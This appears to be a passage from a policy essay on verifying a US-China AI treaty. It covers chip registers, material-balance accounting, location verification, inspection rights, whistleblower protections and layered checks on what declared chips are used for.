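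Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors spot-check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it. This can be very effective if the inspectors sample from the factory's list of chips shipped. Suppose that 1.5% of those chips have disappeared. An inspector who picked 200 serial numbers at random from the list, and asked to see each chip, would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that nobody could produce. Sampling from the data centres' lists would not reveal the missing chips, because anyone hiding a chip would leave it off their list.

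Scarcity also makes diversion harder. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, supply chains can't deliver computing power as fast as AI companies want it, and chip manufacturing is becoming the main constraint. As long as that continues, a diverted batch would leave some paying customer short, and that customer might complain. In a glut, the same diversion might go unnoticed because every customer could still get enough chips.

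### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of combining such records. They start with the material a plant held at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure. The difference is "material unaccounted for". The equivalent for AI chips would be:

opening stock + production − verified retirements − chips counted on site = chips unaccounted for

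For a single country, inspectors would also add imports and subtract exports. As a hypothetical example for the whole world, in millions of H100-equivalents, say that 18 existed at the start of the year, factories made 4, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of 1. There should be 21, but inspectors find only 20.685:

18 + 4 − 1 − 20.685 = 0.315

The gap is 315,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the 21 million that should exist. The real stock is probably larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated it at more than 15 million in January 2026 and found it was doubling about every seven months. If that pace continued, the stock would be near 45 million by the end of November 2026, and a 1.5% gap would be about 675,000.

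A gap of that size could arise without any cheating. If factories made the 4 million chips evenly over the year and each chip took six weeks to get from the factory into a working server, about 460,000 would be in transit on the day of the count. The register therefore needs entries for warehouses and shipments as well as data centres.

Converting chips into H100-equivalents can also create a false gap. Nvidia's B200 counts as roughly 2.3 or 2.5 H100s, depending on the system it is sold in, so using the wrong figure for a million B200s would produce an error of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors should reconcile the declared figures for each chip model separately and convert only at the end.

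Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An honest operator should be able to say which ones are missing and who had them last. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and inspectors can measure it only approximately. In 2003 Japanese officials said that 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what a plant at Tokai had separated over 25 years, was unaccounted for. They later attributed most of it to overestimates and to material in the waste.

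Falsely declaring chips retired is an obvious way to cheat. A state could hide the whole gap with false destruction certificates for 315,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and would ban the resale of salvaged parts without permission.

Inspectors cannot use the equation to detect chips that were missing from the opening stock. If a state hid half a million chips before the first count and inspectors started from that count, the books would still balance every year. To find the hidden chips, inspectors would have to work out the opening stock from past production and then ask where the chips went.

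### The first inventory

Under the MIRI draft, owners would first have to report their chips to their own government. Officials would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip companies (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei), smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq, and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. If a company had bought chips but not reported them, officials would ask what had happened to them.

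Governments would start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these need large buildings, electrical substations and a lot of cooling. Smaller groups of chips are harder to see from above, so the search would depend more on sales records, inspections, and interviews with the people who install servers and cooling systems. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair in secret, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to a monitored site.

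A sales record may identify only the first buyer. The servers could since have gone to a subsidiary, a leasing company or a second-hand dealer, and some early buyers will have gone out of business. Plan A's rule on resales would improve records made after the treaty, but it could not reconstruct earlier sales.

The AI Futures Project expects this kind of search to find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander in *Introducing Plan A*, this is because most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. The estimate comes from a model of how much China could hide, not a trial search. A comment under the project's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the model's result that a competent Chinese effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous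 evidence. The project gives this range an 80% probability.

That is a share of the world's computing power, whereas Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's. China has about 15% of the world's capacity, by the Paris Peace Forum's figure, so the top of the project's range, 1.4% of the world total, would be more than 9% of what China has. Inspectors would then find less than 91% of China's chips. The 98.5% figure is therefore much too confident as a claim about China, although it would be close to the pessimistic end of the project's range if it described the whole world.

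The same comment gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the hidden stock. That is less than 1.4% of the total only if the world has more than 107 million, about five times as many as in the example above. The project is therefore modelling a much larger stock than today's, so even a small percentage of it is many chips. A reply adds that the median does not yet account for the chance that someone detects the covert project.

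The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal. Negotiations could easily take longer than a year, and a government that expected a treaty could start hiding chips when talks began, or earlier. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The 98.5% figure is a useful target for the first inventory, but it is too uncertain for a government to rely on for its security.

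Exchanging declarations early would help, because each side's opening figure would then depend less on records the other handed over later.

### China's own chips

Western sales records do not show the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That would imply about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than the officials' maximum. A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's computing power, so the 2026 plan amounts to around 480,000 H100-equivalents. Actual output may differ from the plan, and other Chinese companies also design AI chips.

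If outsiders misjudged production on that scale by a third, the error would be 160,000 H100-equivalents a year. Over two years, it would add up to the gap in the example.

Researchers can estimate the total in two ways. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any means, while a companion article by Nick Corvino works back from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Using both methods helps because they miss different chips. A count of purchases leaves out unrecorded ones, and an estimate based on known models leaves out chips that a secret project is using.

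Serial numbers could provide a third estimate. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. German records later showed 245, while conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,400. If numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, the estimate is the highest number seen, plus that number divided by the size of the sample, minus 1. If inspectors saw 20 chips of one model and the highest number was 190,000, they would estimate a total of about 199,500, with a typical error of around 10,000. A manufacturer could defeat the method by numbering chips at random, so the treaty would have to require consecutive numbers.

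None of this replaces access to the factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that a state can use alone from those that need the other side's permission, and visits to chip factories need permission. China would have a particular reason to refuse, because Washington could learn from SMIC's wafer counts and yields how well its export controls are working and which piece of equipment to restrict next. Beijing might accept inspectors only if the United States agreed not to use their findings to guide export controls, and such a promise would be hard to check.

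China would have a similar problem with chips that American companies design for their own use, because a chip that Google installs in its own data centre may never appear in a sales record. But TSMC makes Google's processors, so its factory records would show most of the chips missing from sales records.

### How small a group to report

The reporting threshold determines how many owners have to declare their chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10²⁰ operations a second for computing clusters, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month's short-lived AI Diffusion Framework exempted a buyer's first 1,700 or so H100s each year from its national caps. The MIRI draft would cover any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and its designers say the threshold might have to fall to 8.

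The limit of 16 applies to memory as well as speed, so it takes fewer of the newer chips with more memory to reach it. Ten Nvidia H200s would exceed it. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same task. Home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second, which keeps most private owners out of the rules.

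Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly groups of chips of different sizes could complete a training run at the draft's upper limit, and compare those times with how soon they expect the authorities to register the chips. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed compared with the usual 16-bit rating.

| Group size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
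|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would therefore find each group at about the time it could finish a forbidden run, which leaves little margin. This timing also conflicts with the draft's deadline, which gives states 120 days to register every group above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues also consider staggered deadlines, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and a further 30 days for those above 10,000. They note that a slower schedule would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

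For a first exchange of declarations, 10,000 chips would be a sensible threshold, because each government could check most of the other's list with its own satellites. An owner could split a large site into groups of 9,000 chips, so the treaty would need a rule against splitting, like the one the MIRI draft has for its own threshold. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would need a much lower threshold, because a developer with a thousand chips could break it in under two weeks.

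Phones and laptops would stay outside the register in both designs. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. Plan A would reconsider this exemption if production of consumer devices were on course to double. The options would then include tradable production quotas and chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

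### What to publish

Publishing the register would let journalists, academics and countries outside the deal look for errors. It would also make it harder for the US and China to overlook each other's discrepancies when a dispute was inconvenient. But a full register would contain commercially valuable information. A cloud company's orders reveal its plans a year or more ahead, and a factory's output of each chip model helps competitors estimate its yields.

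A public list of chip locations would also show saboteurs what to attack. This matters less for the largest sites, which satellites can already see and companies often announce, than for smaller ones, especially military sites. The MIRI draft treats it as an advantage that the other parties would know where the chips are. It would have chips concentrated in places that other states could disable if a government broke the agreement, because the prospect of losing the chips should discourage a government from trying. Only the other governments need to know the locations for this to work, so the list would not have to be public.

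Arms control offers a compromise. The 1991 START treaty kept the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons in a classified agreement between the two governments. Under its successor, New START, the United States regularly published each side's total numbers of warheads and launchers, while the detailed database stayed secret. A chip treaty could divide its information in a similar way:

| Information | Public | Inspectors only |
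|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Names of the largest owners | All other owners, and military users |
| Quantity | National totals | Numbers at each site |
| Type | Chip models in use | Serial numbers and network equipment |
| Site | Region | Coordinates and floor plans |
| Date | Quarter of delivery | Shipping dates and routes |

Inspectors could check that the declared figures add up, and outsiders could compare national totals with company accounts and trade statistics. Shipping dates should stay secret until after delivery to reduce the risk of theft, since a lorry load of a few dozen AI servers can be worth more than $10 million.

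A government that was not ready to show even the inspectors its full register could commit itself to the contents in advance. It would run the register through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single entry, and give that string to the other side. If inspectors later asked about one site, they could check its entry against the string without seeing the others. This would prevent the government from rewriting its declaration after an awkward question, but the original declaration could still be false.

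### Checks that already exist

The United States already requires some of these checks for sales to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously refused almost all such applications. Astral Codex Ten lists several of the conditions. Sellers must identify their customers much as banks do, and show that those customers identify their own. They must also certify that the sites are physically secure against theft. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller reported, and customers must promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. The rule also limits a product's sales to China, measured in computing power, to half of what the seller ships to American customers.

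A treaty could reuse the customer files to identify the buyer for each entry in the register, and the laboratory tests to identify the chip type. But the rule covers only American technology going to China, so it gives Beijing no information about chips in the United States. Companies that want to make the sale also do much of the checking. The department tightened China's access again in November 2026, so fewer chips may now go through these checks.

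Enforcement is also short of money and staff. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, which Avellar thinks would still be too little. She suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do more of the work, though no system for accrediting them exists yet. On-site inspections are effective but expensive. Remote video tours are cheaper but easier to stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage. Customer checks can stop a bad sale before it happens, but they do not show where the chips are a year later.

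Several American proposals would use the chips themselves to verify where they are. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended location verification for advanced chips but left the details open (TrendForce, *Trump’s AI Action Plan Launches*, 2025). The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have location verification within six months of the bill becoming law. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

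The usual method of locating a chip measures how long a signal takes to reach it and return. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means that the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the estimated area is usually much larger than it would be under ideal conditions.

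Timing a chip's replies to a server is precise enough for many export controls. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and even at the speed of light in a vacuum a signal would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is not in Shenzhen. But a treaty would have to establish which building in Shenzhen the chip was in. Response times from two buildings 20 kilometres apart differ by at most about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can easily obscure, so inspectors would still have to check serial numbers on site.

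The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government. Avellar adds that signal delay reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when they are easiest to divert.

China is also likely to distrust any tracking system that only the United States controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. For a treaty, China would probably want to run some of the timing servers itself and inspect the chips' software.

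## Audit rights: what inspectors could enter, see and copy

Signals from a chip can suggest that it is in Shenzhen, but an inspector has to enter the building to confirm it, and will also see things unrelated to the treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, adds that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. A treaty could begin with the audit rights that prove a lot about compliance but reveal little else.

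### Routine visits, cameras and seals

On a routine visit to a declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that such visits could begin immediately, since they need people and security cameras but no new technology. But a site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers, and ten inspectors who each checked one server a minute would need nearly three working days. The operator's software could list every serial number in seconds, but the operator could alter the list, so inspectors would have to open at least a random sample of servers.

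A count proves that the declared chips exist and are in the right place, but showing what they have been calculating takes technical monitoring. The host reveals little by opening a commercial site to inspectors. Military sites are harder, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even a site's location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. The treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have states keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, which would limit what inspectors see. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours.

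Inspectors at a chip factory would want to know how many chips it can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating an upper limit from the floor area and the number of lithography machines. Inspectors could also take chips from the production line to check for any features the treaty requires. The owner would mainly fear revealing its yields and production methods, which an experienced engineer could partly infer by walking through the plant.

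Inspectors can learn a lot about a site without entering it. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Such monitoring would work well for AI servers, because each weighs more than 100 kilograms. It would work less well at a chip factory, where a worker could carry out a processor in a pocket.

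Between visits, cameras could watch the doors and loading bays, and seals could show whether anyone had opened a rack. The IAEA puts a unique identifier on each of its seals, so nobody can simply replace a broken one. Together, cameras and seals could prove that the chips counted on the last visit had not left. But AI servers need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 17 faults a day, and technicians would break seals to fix some of them. The treaty would have to require a repair log, and inspectors would have to check it against the camera footage.

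The host would worry about what else the cameras recorded, such as staff faces or the cooling system's layout. The footage could stay on site, in a cabinet that neither side can open alone, until the inspectors come to watch it.

### Short-notice visits to suspect sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA's annual inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed (Kerr and Nikitin, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, 2017). The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at shorter notice and lets them wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but they need give only two hours for another building on a site where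 they are already working (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2021).

Other agreements strike the balance differently:

| Agreement | Where inspectors can go | Notice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Nuclear-related sites, and other places the agency names | 24 hours, sometimes 2 | The agency must choose sites selectively |
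| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any place in a member state | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | The host may cover irrelevant items |
| New START | Bases and other sites on an agreed list | Short | 18 visits a year |
| Treaty text on the book's website | Any suspected site | 24 hours | Majority vote of the council; 20 visits a year to each country |

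Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member state. The convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. *Article X*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, would instead require a majority of its 15-member council to approve each visit. If every member voted, an accused state would need seven others to vote with it to block a visit, and fewer if some stayed away.

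No state demanded a challenge inspection, the stronger right, in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. Under a US-China treaty, the suspect may itself be one of the world's two most powerful countries. The same researchers propose that unusual computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The two countries would still have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and a low threshold would trigger inspections over ordinary events such as power cuts.

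The convention's timetable would not suit AI either. Its annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, allows up to 36 hours to bring inspectors from the border to the site, and then up to 72 hours to settle the site's boundary. With the initial 12 hours' notice, the host could have five days to prepare. During that time inspectors can examine lorries leaving the site, but not people or private cars. Chemical weapons leave residues that are hard to remove in five days, whereas someone could delete the logs of a training run in minutes and drive away with the finished model on a disk. The text on the book's website would shorten the delay to 24 hours and let officials search people as they leave. That would still be long enough to delete the logs, but not to remove 10,000 chips unseen. Surprise visits would therefore be much better for finding hidden chips than for proving how they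 had been used.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention follow a procedure called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything hidden does not break the rules. New START used a similar compromise. Inspectors could choose one missile at short notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the host could cover the warheads before the inspectors counted them.

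A data centre would need different rules, because the computers are the evidence. The host could reasonably hide customers' files and military staff, but not the network cables, the chips' serial numbers or the activity logs. Choosing rooms at random would still work. If a site had 50 server halls, inspectors could pick five after they arrived, so the operator would not know in advance which ones to clean up.

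Inspectors would also need a reason to suspect a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that they did not always match. Such a mismatch would be a reasonable ground for a visit.

New START also shows that compliance is harder to verify when inspections stop. Inspections ended during the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. If inspectors had still been able to count warheads, it would have been easier to determine whether Russia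 did.

### Records, interviews and auditors inside companies

Most evidence about a training run is in documents. Inspectors would want the training code, experiment logs, electricity bills and records of which team used which chips. No single record proves much, since an operator can falsify it, but to avoid detection, false records have to agree with one another and with the meter readings.

It matters a great deal whether inspectors may copy the records or only read them. For medium-sized training runs, the treaty text on the book's website would require states to hand over all the training code. Inspectors could look at the training data under supervision, with safeguards against copying, but the agency could demand copies of the model itself, both during training and at the end. The safeguards therefore cover only the data, which is usually worth less to a developer than the code or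 the model. Copying would do limited damage under that treaty because it allows no new frontier models. Plan A does allow them, so the same right would give inspectors some of the most valuable files in the world.

A state can ask nuclear inspectors to read sensitive design documents on its own premises. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to code and require that any copy needed as evidence stay on site, in a safe sealed by both sides.

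Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. If two engineers describe the same month's work differently, inspectors know where to look next. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends regular interviews with staff, partly because a company might otherwise stop a worried employee from contacting inspectors. If inspectors interview everyone, nobody attracts suspicion by talking to them. Governments would want an official in the room, for fear that inspectors might ask about military projects or recruit spies. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, inside or outside Iraq. Many of the scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, probably because they feared what would happen if they could not prove what they had said.

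*Article IX*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, would go further and track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do research that the treaty restricts. It cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. Inspectors could keep track of 150 people, but Scher and colleagues put the number with relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands, and a government could train new people unknown to inspectors.

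Auditors who worked permanently inside AI companies would see the most. They could confirm that a company was running the code it had declared and had carried out its safety tests. They would also notice changes that visiting inspectors miss, such as a team that stops coming to meetings. A company could respond by moving the forbidden work to an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. The drafters would therefore also place auditors in former AI research organisations and in projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

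Resident auditors would also learn the most about what companies want to keep secret. Guards can stop an auditor from leaving with a disk, but not from remembering a new training method and writing it down at home. Plan A's openness would largely remove this problem, since the method would already be public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls full openness "a very tall order" because it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system based on independent auditors, some of them inside the companies. METR itself does this kind of work. Such a system would be easier to adopt, but the auditors would have to keep secrets that Plan A would have made public.

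### The odds of catching a violator

Inspectors could not be everywhere. Suppose that there are 200 declared sites, that two of them are breaking the rules, and that inspectors visit 40 chosen at random. The chance that they miss both violators is:

160/200 × 159/199 ≈ 0.64

They would therefore have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one violator. If they drew a new random sample of 40 in each of five rounds, that chance would rise to about 89%, because the chance of missing both sites every time would be 0.64⁵, or about 0.11.

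Inspectors could do better by visiting a different 40 sites each time, since five rounds would then cover all 200. But the operator of a site they had just visited could break the rules safely until the cycle ended. A sensible schedule would guarantee every site one visit per cycle and add some surprise repeat visits.

These are only the chances of entering the right building. The inspectors also have to notice what is wrong, and the odds drop quickly if they might not:

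| Chance that a visit to a violator exposes it | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 89% |
| 50% | 19% | 65% |
| 20% | 8% | 34% |

Even this table may be too optimistic, because it treats each visit as an independent chance to detect a violation. If a forged log fools one team of inspectors, it will probably fool the next, and extra visits would add little. If inspection rounds were a year apart, a thousand H100s could also start and finish a forbidden 12-day training run between visits, and inspectors would have to detect it from the records.

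More visits would be feasible. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or more than two per facility, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. At the same rate, 200 data centres would receive over 400 visits a year. Finding inspectors who could recognise a violation may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years, so it regularly loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate with that rule would lose trained staff to the companies it inspects.

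### What earlier treaties suggest about who should inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues did their study at a two-day event in April 2026 organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students worked with the centre's data. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and sorted them by who did the inspecting: the parties themselves, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation.

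One study found that in treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Organisations supplied the inspectors for 4.9% of the mechanisms in those treaties, compared with 47.4% in treaties with more members. These percentages fit 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38, respectively.

"National technical means" is the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence tools that a state operates itself. The treaties studied contained ten promises not to interfere with these tools and seven not to hide things from them, and all 17 were in two-country treaties. The text on the book's website includes both promises in a treaty open to every state, which would be new.

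The researchers also found that organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring by a new organisation, which would send inspectors when something looks wrong.

The study is a quick analysis of a small sample, and it cannot separate the effect of who inspected from the effect of what they inspected. Many of the two-country agreements limited American and Soviet or Russian missiles, which inspectors can count during a visit. The IAEA monitors nuclear material that could disappear between visits, so it would need cameras regardless of who employed its staff. Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles, but the chips can be misused between counts. That seems a better reason for continuous monitoring than the study's historical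 frequencies, and it applies even if American and Chinese officials do the work themselves.

### Chinese regulators and American courts

Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and ministries, local governments and favoured companies can press them to overlook a breach. A regulator might start by under-reporting one training run and later find it hard to stop. Several treaty proposals wrongly assume that each country has a regulator able to resist its government. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence, gives such regulators a central role.

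Local officials in China can undermine rules even when Beijing wants them enforced. During the campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Their behaviour changed only when the central government bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams. Provincial officials may have a similar motive to protect AI companies and data centres, which bring investment and prestige. Treaty inspectors should therefore choose the sites and take the readings themselves rather than rely on provincial reports. Beijing may see some benefit in this, since it would learn more about what its provinces were doing.

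China's civil nuclear industry suggests that the Chinese agencies working with inspectors need not be independent of the Party. The China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration both belong to ministries under Party control, yet they work with IAEA inspectors, and by most accounts the arrangement is a success. The inspectors need technical competence and reliable access from their Chinese counterparts. But the precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil plants to offer for inspection and keeps its weapons programme closed. An AI treaty that exempted military chips would exclude the ones that worry the United States most.

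A weak regulator would matter more for a ban on research. The text on the book's website would rely on a national agency in each country to find and punish scientists who broke the ban, which foreign inspectors could not easily do themselves.

The United States would have different difficulties, because American companies have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such protections by requiring the host to grant the greatest access that its constitution permits. The Senate approved the convention on the condition that, if an owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would first obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A judge might not accept a satellite picture of a new substation as probable cause, and might not rule within 24 hours.

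Congress could reduce the problem by making inspection a condition of owning a large number of AI chips. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries such as mining. Congress would also have to let AI inspectors see more than IAEA inspectors can now see in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, IAEA inspectors normally cannot examine research, personnel or patent data, and AI inspectors would need the research data most.

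The U.S. Code also lets the president refuse any chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the United States would be unlikely to accept from China. But the convention itself only lets the host protect secrets inside a site, not keep inspectors out. If both countries had this power of refusal under an AI treaty, either could close the sites the other most wanted to see. A narrower rule would let each country reject particular inspectors, as the president already can, and cover particular equipment, but not refuse the visit.

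### Whistleblowers

An insider may know about a hidden site years before an inspector does. The text on the book's website would protect employees, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, as well as their families. It would make punishing them a violation of the treaty, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, let them report anonymously and require states to offer them asylum.

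Paying whistleblowers can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the three shared $83 million.

That programme works because the American government wants to catch the banks. The same incentives should work under an AI treaty if a company hides a training run from its government. But if the government is running the covert project, the officials who are supposed to protect whistleblowers have the strongest reason to silence them. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described its weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him,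 and he spent 18 years in prison. A promise of asylum would not have helped him once he was abducted, and it offers little to an engineer whose employer holds their passport.

A government could also choose a small, vetted team for a covert project and keep their families in the country. Chinese law severely punishes disclosing state secrets. An American who told an international agency about a classified project could also face prison, unless Congress made such reports legal. The two countries could at least agree that speaking to a treaty inspector is never a crime. Neither could be sure the other would honour that, but a prosecution would itself be a warning sign.

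Inspectors would also have to treat tips with caution. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government used it to argue for war. A short-notice visit can test a claim about a hidden data centre in a day or two if the host lets the inspectors in.

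## Checking what declared chips are used for

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still does not know how the operator will use them after the visit. The operator could switch them within a day from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification points out that most chips used for inference can also train models. Chips specialised for inference, such as Groq's, would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, but a determined state might use them anyway. MIRI's researchers would prefer chips designed so that they cannot train models, but replacing the millions already installed would take years. Until then, a treaty that allows inference but limits training will need checks on what the chips are running.

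### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification to check declared work and look for undeclared work. The proposal is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | Requires trust in the chip's suppliers; older chips may need replacing |
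| Network taps | A record of data sent between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that may contradict one another | Staff may lie successfully |
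| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", and think that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance alone. Chips, external devices and people do seem independent. A flaw hidden in a chip would not change the reading on a power meter or stop an engineer from talking. But layers of the same kind share weaknesses. Taps and sensors both need a trusted group of computers to analyse their data, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, whom a government could frighten into silence. Intelligence is the only layer the inspecting state could run without the other's consent, although some of its best sources would be those same employees.

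Layers of verification are much more likely to detect a violation if they fail independently. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of detecting it, together they have an 87.5% chance. If the same tricks defeat all three, so that they always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50%.

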